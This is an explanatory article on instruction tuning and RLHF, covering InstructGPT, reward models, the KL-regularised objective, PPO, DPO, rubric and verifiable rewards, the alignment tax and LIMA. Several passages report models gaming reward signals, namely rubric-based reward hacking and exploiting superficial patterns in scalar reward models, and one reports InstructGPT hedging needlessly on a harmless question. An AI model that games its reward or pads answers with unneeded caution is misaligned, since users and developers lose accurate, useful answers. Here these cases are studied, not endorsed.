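# Instruction tuning with human feedback, and whether it closes the gap between model answers and human answers

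## What are instruction tuning and RLHF, and what gap are they meant to close?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two kinds of further training that turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses to them, while RLHF trains it on people's choices between responses. Both methods became widely known with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and developers still use them alongside several others. Researchers disagree about how close the resulting answers come to those of a knowledgeable person, partly because they measure different things.

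### From continuing a text to answering it

A base model is a model trained only to predict text, and a prompt is the text a user gives it. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" A base model might well continue with "How do I get red wine out of a carpet? How do I get grass stains out of jeans?", because a question like this often appears on the web in a list of similar ones. After instruction tuning, the same model would give an answer, such as "Rinse the stain with cold water, rub in some detergent and wash the shirt." After RLHF, the answer might add "Make sure the stain has gone before you tumble-dry the shirt, because heat can set it." The base model may well have learned that fact already, but people who saw both versions chose the one with the warning, and the training then made answers of that kind more likely.

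Real models behave in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output began correctly with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had undergone RLHF and other further training, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped. In an OpenAI example reproduced in Kuhlmann's university lecture slides, *LLM alignment*, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. This behaviour was also a commercial problem for OpenAI, since access to GPT was the only product it sold at the time, as Fortune (2022) noted.

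This behavior is expected, because GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to "safely perform the language task that the user wants", as OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) puts it.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, addresses the problem by training a model on examples of requests and the right responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing research datasets and wrote ten templates for each, so that a pair of English and French sentences became a request ("Please translate this sentence to French") followed by the right response. They trained a model of 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on the mixture and tested it on kinds of task that they had left out. Without any examples in the prompt, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.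 When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions and trained on inputs and outputs alone, performance on unseen tasks fell substantially, so practising many tasks does not fully explain the gain. The gain also depended on model size, since instruction tuning worsened performance on unseen tasks in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Many requests have no single correct answer, which limits what a model can learn from examples. Kuhlmann also points out that instruction tuning penalises mistakes word by word, although many mistakes only show at the level of the conversation. RLHF works on whole answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer by predicting how much people would prefer it. During reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, receives scores and shifts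 towards what scores well. A penalty usually discourages it from moving too far from the reference model, a copy of itself from before this stage. Lambert adds that RLHF, unlike instruction tuning, also shows the model what to avoid.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In 2022 it was mostly instruction tuning and RLHF. Lambert now counts RLHF as one of several components. Another is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, a method many developers use to train models in reasoning. Evidence for RLHF therefore has to come from an experiment that holds the other stages fixed, not from the success of a current assistant alone.

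There is some dispute about how much these stages teach a model new abilities and how much they bring out abilities it already has. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that its training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. Lambert thinks this explanation is reasonable for light post-training but doubts that it still fits the leading models, where reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computation.

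### Instruction prompt tuning is something else

Discussions of medical models in particular tend to mention another method, instruction prompt tuning, and phrases such as "instruction-prompt RLHF" conflate it with RLHF. The methods are easy to confuse because of their names, but they have little in common except that both involve people.

Instruction prompt tuning grew out of prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) describe in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. A language model first converts each piece of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Lester and colleagues added a few vectors in front that correspond to no words. Without changing the model itself, they adjusted these vectors until it produced the right outputs on labelled examples. For a model with 11 billion parameters, five added vectors contain 20,480 adjustable numbers. With 100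 added vectors, a model of that size did as well on a set of eight language-understanding tasks as one that Lester and colleagues had retrained in full.

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), the paper behind the medical model Med-PaLM, put such a learned prefix in front of an ordinary written prompt with instructions and worked examples, and called the combination instruction prompt tuning. Clinicians wrote a small set of answers for the training and removed those they did not consider good enough to imitate. Nobody chose between two answers in this training, and it used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

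Specialists classify the method differently. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2023) classifies it as prompting, alongside techniques that leave the model unchanged. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, treat "soft" instructions made of numbers as a separate subject from human-readable textual instructions. A good result from Med-PaLM supports learning from a few expert examples but is not evidence about whether RLHF works.

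### Where the methods come from

Today's assistants combine two lines of research. The first built instruction datasets covering many tasks, and produced models such as Wei and colleagues' FLAN. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) gathered prompts from 36 contributors for another such model, T0. With 11 billion parameters, T0 equalled or beat GPT-3, a model sixteen times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets of kinds absent from T0's training. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) later assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each with a written definition. The second line of research trained models using human comparisons. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used this technique to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. From 2019 researchers applied it to language models, mostly for one task at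 a time, especially summarisation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used it to make GPT-3 follow "a broad class of written instructions", and called the result InstructGPT.

RLHF here means the wider use of human feedback, to train a model that takes any written instruction. A model trained on comparisons only to summarise forum posts is an important precursor, but its success doesn't show what happens when the next prompt may be a tax question or a request for a poem.

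### Three gaps between model answers and human answers

Ouyang and colleagues set out to close the gap between predicting web text and doing what the user wants. Their main evidence is that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. This compares two models, so it doesn't show how model answers compare with human answers. People who ask about the gap between model and human answers may have any of three differences in mind.

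The quality gap is the difference between how highly judges rate model answers and how highly they rate human answers. Researchers often measure it by showing judges two answers without their sources and reporting a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one source to the other. Wang and colleagues report that their model Tk-Instruct responded at least as well as the reference answer in 77% of test cases. That figure counts ties as well as wins, so it is not a win rate.

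The resemblance gap is the difference between model and human answers in style, content, variety or errors, regardless of which are better. The outcome gap is the difference in results between people who act on model answers and people who act on human answers or other help.

The example below shows how these differ, using invented answers to "Is blood in phlegm serious?", one of the common searches that *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* collected. A clinician writes: "A streak of blood often comes from an infection, but have it looked at in the next day or two. If there is more than a streak, or you have chest pain or trouble breathing, go to an emergency department now."

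One model's answer is a page long. It opens with a kind word, lists eight possible causes under headings, including bronchitis, cancer and a clot in the lung, and explains the tests a doctor may order. Only the last paragraph mentions when to seek emergency care. Judges who read both answers at leisure may well prefer this one because it is more complete, and if so, the quality gap has closed or even reversed. The resemblance gap is wide, since hardly any clinician replies to a patient like this. The outcome depends on whether a frightened reader gets as far as the advice about emergency care.

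Another model's answer is as short and plain as the clinician's: "A streak of blood often comes from an infection and clears up by itself. If you still see it in a month, have it looked at." A lay judge might rate the two answers about equally, but a doctor would rate the model's lower because a reader with a clot in the lung could die from following it.

Quality ratings can also differ depending on what raters are asked. Med-PaLM's answers agreed with scientific consensus as often as clinicians' answers did (92.9%), but raters found wrong or inappropriate content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers and 1.4% of the clinicians'. The same raters estimated how likely each answer was to cause harm, and how severe the harm might be, assuming someone might act on the answer. These estimates are useful, but they belong to the quality gap because nobody in the study acted on the answers.

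### Which human?

Each of these gaps is measured against people, and studies differ widely in whom they choose. The person may be a crowd worker, who earns a small sum per item and has an incentive to be quick, or an unpaid forum user, who may have long experience or none. It may also be a professional who answers between appointments and knows much more than the reply contains, or a specialist with unlimited time, a library and a colleague to check the draft. A model that matches the crowd worker may have shown only that it does not get tired. Matching the unhurried specialist would be a far stronger result, though arguably a less relevant one for most users, whose realistic alternatives are the hurried professional, the forum or a search engine.

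Calling an answer "human" often leaves this choice unstated. The medical questions in the LiveQA collection came with reference answers that its compilers had taken from trusted sources such as the US National Institutes of Health website. For the comparison with Med-PaLM, clinicians wrote new answers to a sample of the same questions. Either set could be called "the human answers", but one may be harder to beat than the other. On PubMedQA, a test with questions about biomedical abstracts, the instruction-tuned model Flan-PaLM scored 79.0%, while a single human rater scored 78.0%. A panel that discussed its answers might have scored higher.

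In summarisation, the result does seem to depend on which human summaries the models are compared with. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in a page that Kuhlmann reproduces, used human feedback to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Their labellers preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset, which Reddit users had written. On news articles, the same models only came close to matching the reference summaries. Because the models had trained on Reddit posts and were given the news articles without further training, the weaker result could be due to the unfamiliar material, to competition from professional rather than amateur writers, or to both.

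The results also depend on who supplies the feedback and who judges the answers. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to "human values" at large. The contractors also did most of the judging, which makes the evaluation look circular. To check this, OpenAI brought in labellers who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. However, the new labellers came from similar sources, so their agreement gives little indication of what a physician or a translator would have chosen.

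## How does human feedback change what a model says?

Human feedback changes how likely a model is to give each possible answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, and repeats, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Instruction tuning shifts these probabilities towards answers that people wrote, and RLHF shifts them towards answers that people would choose. RLHF can therefore produce better answers than its training examples, as well as answers that people would rarely write.

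### Imitating written answers

Instruction tuning starts from a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$ with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. Training tries to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. Here the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives token $t$ of the demonstration, given the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. If the demonstrator wrote "Rinse the stain with cold water" and the model gave "cold" a probability of 0.5, that token would add 0.69 to the loss. If the probability were 0.01, it would add 4.61.

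Instruction tuning uses the same loss as training on web text. According to Lambert, it differs mainly in its data and in leaving the prompt's tokens out of the loss calculation, so that the model learns to answer users rather than predict their questions.

Over many demonstrations, a model gets the lowest loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes supervised training in these terms, as minimising the divergence between the training set's distribution and the model's. A model that imitated a crowd perfectly would therefore make the crowd's mistakes as often as the crowd does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognise the misconception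 but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Likewise, a coding assistant should be able to recognise common programming errors but should write code as well as the few good programmers do.

During InstructGPT's training, the model's answers improved even as it got worse at predicting human answers it had not seen. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, going through them 16 times. The loss on unseen demonstrations showed that the model was overfitting after one pass, but further passes still improved its reward-model scores and its ratings from people.

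### Turning choices into a score

For the next stage, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Developers usually convert such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the probability of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference:

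$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. An answer wins 73% of comparisons if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. The difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds, so two points mean odds of about 7.4 to 1.

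Nobody can observe these hidden scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. They usually take the instruction-tuned model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $D$ is the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer that won, $y_l$ is the answer that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the collection. Scoring the winner one point above the loser costs 0.31, while scoring it one point below costs 1.31.

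InstructGPT's language models had up to 175 billion parameters, but the reward model used to train them had only 6 billion because larger reward models could be unstable. To test how well reward models predict the choices of people whose data they weren't trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and repeatedly trained on four and held out the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the held-out group. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

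Reward scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and two terrible answers can differ by as much as two excellent ones. Comparisons among model answers therefore give no direct information about how any of them would compare with an expert's. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, but this only sets the scale's zero point. A single scale also cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it merges judges with opposite tastes into one score.

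### The objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a collection of prompts, and the first term is the average reward of the model's answers to them. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the instruction-tuned model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the trained model's answers. It measures how much more likely training has made these answers, and it is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model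 close to its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

One reason for the penalty is that a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, as Rafailov and colleagues explain. Korbak and colleagues give a reason that would apply even to a perfect reward model, which is that maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made output less fluent and less varied. They grant that there is a case for producing only the best answer, as when a reader wants a single translation, but argue that a full range of probabilities also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

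The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The trained model assigns each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. For a single prompt, moving the penalty inside the average turns the objective into

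$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The numerator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$, so the whole expression equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the model $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the expression.

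To see the solution at work, suppose that a model has only three possible answers to the question about red wine on a cotton shirt, with these invented probabilities and rewards:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wash the shirt | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B: cold water and detergent, then wash | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C: the same, with a warning about the dryer | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

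At $\beta = 1$, the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the trained probabilities. At $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers become 1, 7.39 and 54.6, which raises C's probability to about 0.80. The average reward rises from 0.70 before training to 1.35 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.76 at $\beta = 0.5$.

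Answer B becomes slightly less common at $\beta = 1$, even though judges prefer it to the usual answer. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt must sum to 1, and the increase in C leaves less for B. The example also shows how the penalty prevents collapse onto a single answer. A model that always gave answer C would earn a reward of 2 but, at $\beta = 1$, incur a penalty of 1.61. Its net score would be 0.39, compared with 0.70 for the reference model without any training and 1.03 for the mixture in the table.

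### Better than the demonstrators, and less like them

Since the rewards come from the Bradley-Terry model, the solution also has a direct reading in terms of people's choices. For any two answers to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)} \times \left(\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x)}{P(B \text{ beats } A \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

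At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the model's odds of giving A instead of B by the odds that a judge would choose A. Smaller values of $\beta$ raise the judges' odds to a higher power. If six judges in ten prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A mild preference among judges can therefore lead the model to give A almost every time. The multiplier is the same whether the judges preferred A for its accuracy or for its headings.

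RLHF can train a model to write better answers than the people who wrote its demonstrations, because judges can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Rafailov and colleagues also note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. If the instruction-tuned model gives an excellent answer one time in five, RLHF can make that answer the usual one, even if no demonstrator consistently wrote that well.

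The same shift in probabilities makes the model write less like people. Suppose the reference probabilities in the example matched human habits exactly, so that half of all people would just say "wash the shirt". After training at $\beta = 0.5$, the model gives that answer 4% of the time. Judges are happier with its answers, so the quality gap has narrowed or reversed, but the resemblance gap has opened. The answers also become somewhat less varied. The same process makes confident errors more common where judges favour a confident tone over a correct fact.

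Imitation still influences the result through the reference model. Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian inference (updating a prior belief in light of evidence), with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models give almost any string of words some tiny probability, so the formula rules out very little in principle. In practice, reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training, and an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will probably never come up. A strong starting model therefore matters a great deal, which gives some support to the view that light post-training brings out abilities more than it creates them.

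### Approximating the solution with PPO

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ possible answers of 200 tokens. Developers therefore approximate the solution by sampling. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017.

In each round, the current model receives a customer's prompt, drawn from a set of 31,000, and writes an answer, which the reward model scores. At every token, the training program subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, equal to $\beta$ times the log ratio between the current model and the reference model. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the answer. A token's advantage is how much better the result was than that estimate. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage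 more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and then the model writes new answers.

A batch of samples gives only a rough idea of the right direction, so a large step could ruin the model. PPO limits each update by maximising, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Z.ai on its model, sets $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.2 and $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28. Once a good token has become 28% more likely, or a bad one 20% less likely, moving its probability further in that direction doesn't improve the objective. Clipping limits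 how far the model moves from its last version, whereas the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference model.

PPO falls short of the exact solution. It uses only a sample of answers, and the reward model becomes less reliable as the language model's answers diverge from those that people compared. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from instruction-tuned models rather than models already being trained with PPO. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can alternate between collecting new comparisons and training. To counter a loss of performance on standard tests, they also added a term to the objective that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary web text well, weighted by a coefficient $\gamma$.

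Later developers have changed the algorithm further. To train GLM-5 in reasoning, its developers used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value function. The model writes 32 answers to the same prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The developers also removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement. Without the penalty, the goal is only to maximise reward, so the exponential formula does not describe it. Removing the penalty may do less harm in mathematics than in conversation, since many different solutions can be correct and share the top reward.

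### DPO: the same target without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target by another route. They took the exact solution and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the trained model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels out. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

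$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer.

The wine example confirms that the differences between the reward model's scores can be recovered by comparing the language model's probabilities with the reference model's. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of answer C grew by a factor of 2.65, whose logarithm is 0.97. The probability of answer A shrank to 0.36 of its former value, whose logarithm is −1.03. The logarithms differ by 2, as do the two answers' rewards.

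Training with DPO resembles instruction tuning more than reinforcement learning. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, making larger changes when the current model ranks them in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's language could degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it matched or outperformed existing methods in summarisation and short dialogue.

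DPO and PPO share a target but can produce different models in practice. Their equivalence assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices and that there are enough comparisons to learn from. Standard DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, while PPO uses scores for the model's current answers, including new kinds of mistake. Lambert recalls that DPO had little visible impact until late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step). It then spread quickly among groups that publish their models. Lambert thinks that reinforcement learning, which takes more resources, still tends to give better results, though he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify.

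### Where rewards come from in 2025 and 2026

The exact solution holds for any reward, whatever its source. Human comparisons suit almost any task, but they are expensive, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models built from them can be opaque. Developers have therefore added other sources of reward, and some now use few human comparisons.

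AI feedback is the smallest change to the pipeline. A language model replaces the labeller and compares or grades answers using written criteria, so people supply the criteria instead of the individual judgements. The trained model then moves towards what the AI judge prefers, and the formula also amplifies any preferences that people do not share.

For tasks with checkable answers, a program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run code against tests. Training on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term Lambert and colleagues coined in 2024 for Tülu 3. That model's training used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs but only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach central to its reasoning model R1. Because a reward for correct answers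 does not depend on anyone's taste, it does not train a model to write like a person or to please one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that developers still have to decide what to reward and by how much, and that they may want to add rewards for style or length.

Advice, essays and most medical questions have no answer that a program can check in this way. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, has a language model judge each criterion and combines the results in a weighted average:

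$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight. For the question about blood in phlegm, a clinician might give a weight of 5 to saying when to seek emergency care, 2 to naming infection as a common cause, and 1 to brevity. With scores of 0 or 1, a long answer that meets the first two criteria earns 7/8, or 0.875. A short one that omits the emergency advice earns 3/8. A lay judge who compared the two answers might have missed this difference, so an expert's list can bring in knowledge that ordinary comparisons lack.

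*DEEPRUBRIC* generates its criteria automatically, but experts can also write or select them. *RUBAS* (2026) cites work that uses rubrics for medical and scientific reasoning, and expert-curated rubrics for complex multi-turn tasks.

Recent technical reports show large developers combining these sources. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, pairs verifiable rewards with a rubric that the model applies to its own outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model. Rules and test cases supply the reward where they can, and elsewhere the language model itself judges answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this approach requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

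DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but other evidence gives reason for caution. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rubric is still a proxy for quality. In its experiments, judges who used rubrics preferred the model after reinforcement learning, while judges without rubrics preferred the earlier version. This happened even when a stronger model checked the criteria.

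Z.ai mixes several kinds of reward for GLM-5 because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Models that output a single score give steady signals, but the language model can learn to exploit superficial patterns in them. Language models acting as judges are harder to exploit this way, but their scores vary more. Z.ai also noticed that training purely on model-generated answers tends to produce verbose, formulaic text, so it brought human writing back into this stage, using answers by experts as examples of style and quality. The aim was to make the model's answers resemble human ones more closely, since optimising for a score tends to make them less alike.

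The model that reaches users may be a further step away from these rewards. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. It then used more than ten of these specialists as teachers, training the final model to match their token probabilities on answers the final model had written. This technique, on-policy distillation, replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek's previous model. Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also combine specialists in this way, although developers are far from unanimous about it. In such a model, a human preference may have passed through a rubric, a judge and a teacher before it affects an answer.

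## How much of the improvement comes from human feedback?

Researchers measure what human feedback contributes by comparing the same model before and after that stage of training. In the clearest experiment with human judges, most of the improvement over the base model came from instruction tuning, and RLHF added a smaller improvement that judges still noticed. Other experiments suggest that a well-written prompt can replace much of the training, at least for simple requests. The contribution of human feedback is harder to isolate in the best-documented recent models, because AI systems supplied most of the preferences used to train them.

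### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found InstructGPT's contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had done well on a screening test that measured how they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. They put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the model was judged by a somewhat different standard from the one used to train it.

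The contractors wrote the demonstrations for instruction tuning and ranked model answers to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, and over 96% were in English. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed no training data.

Of the prompts in the ranking data, 45.6% were requests to generate text, such as a short story. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summarisation 4.2%. The rest were classification, extraction, questions about a supplied text and other tasks.

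GPT-3 came last in Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons. It did better with a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions, the instruction-tuned model did better again, and the RLHF models did best. At 175 billion parameters, judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and to the prompted GPT-3's in 71%. InstructGPT's win rate against the instruction-tuned model of the same size, which isolates the effect of RLHF, was 73%.

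Judges also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This preference reflects how poorly a base model works as an assistant more than how much the small model knew.

The choice of instructions mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and another on about a million from T0. Both models did about as well as the prompted GPT-3 and worse than the model tuned on 13,000 demonstrations. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and the T0 model in 79%. One reason is that research datasets favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

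None of these win rates is evidence that the models answer as well as people, because each one compares a model with another model. The contractors' own demonstrations would have been a natural human baseline, but Ouyang and colleagues report no win rate against them.

Human feedback may also have made InstructGPT hedge unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

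### The alignment tax

RLHF also made the model worse at some other tasks, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Without a remedy, the model fell behind GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on French-to-English translation, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the reference model lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing ordinary web text into the training worked better. With this added text, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD.

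The alignment tax, a loss of general ability after tuning on human feedback, persists in newer models. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tuned an already post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. Training on all the helpfulness comparisons raised the model's alignment score by 3.8 points but lowered its average on five general benchmarks by 5.4 points, to 71.5.

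The size of the loss depends on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a version of DPO that also keeps training the model to imitate good answers. The model's scores for extracting information stayed within five points of their earlier level, and it lost little skill at producing structured data, but its performance on a routing task collapsed. At least 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely.

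### A thousand good examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether developers need RLHF at all. They tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on only 1,000 examples. They chose 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform, helpful tone, and took 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts.

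LIMA's answers were at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. These figures include ties, so GPT-4's answers were better in the other 57% of its comparisons. The result against DaVinci003 attracted the most attention because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. But DaVinci003 also had a different base model, and a better base could explain LIMA's advantage.

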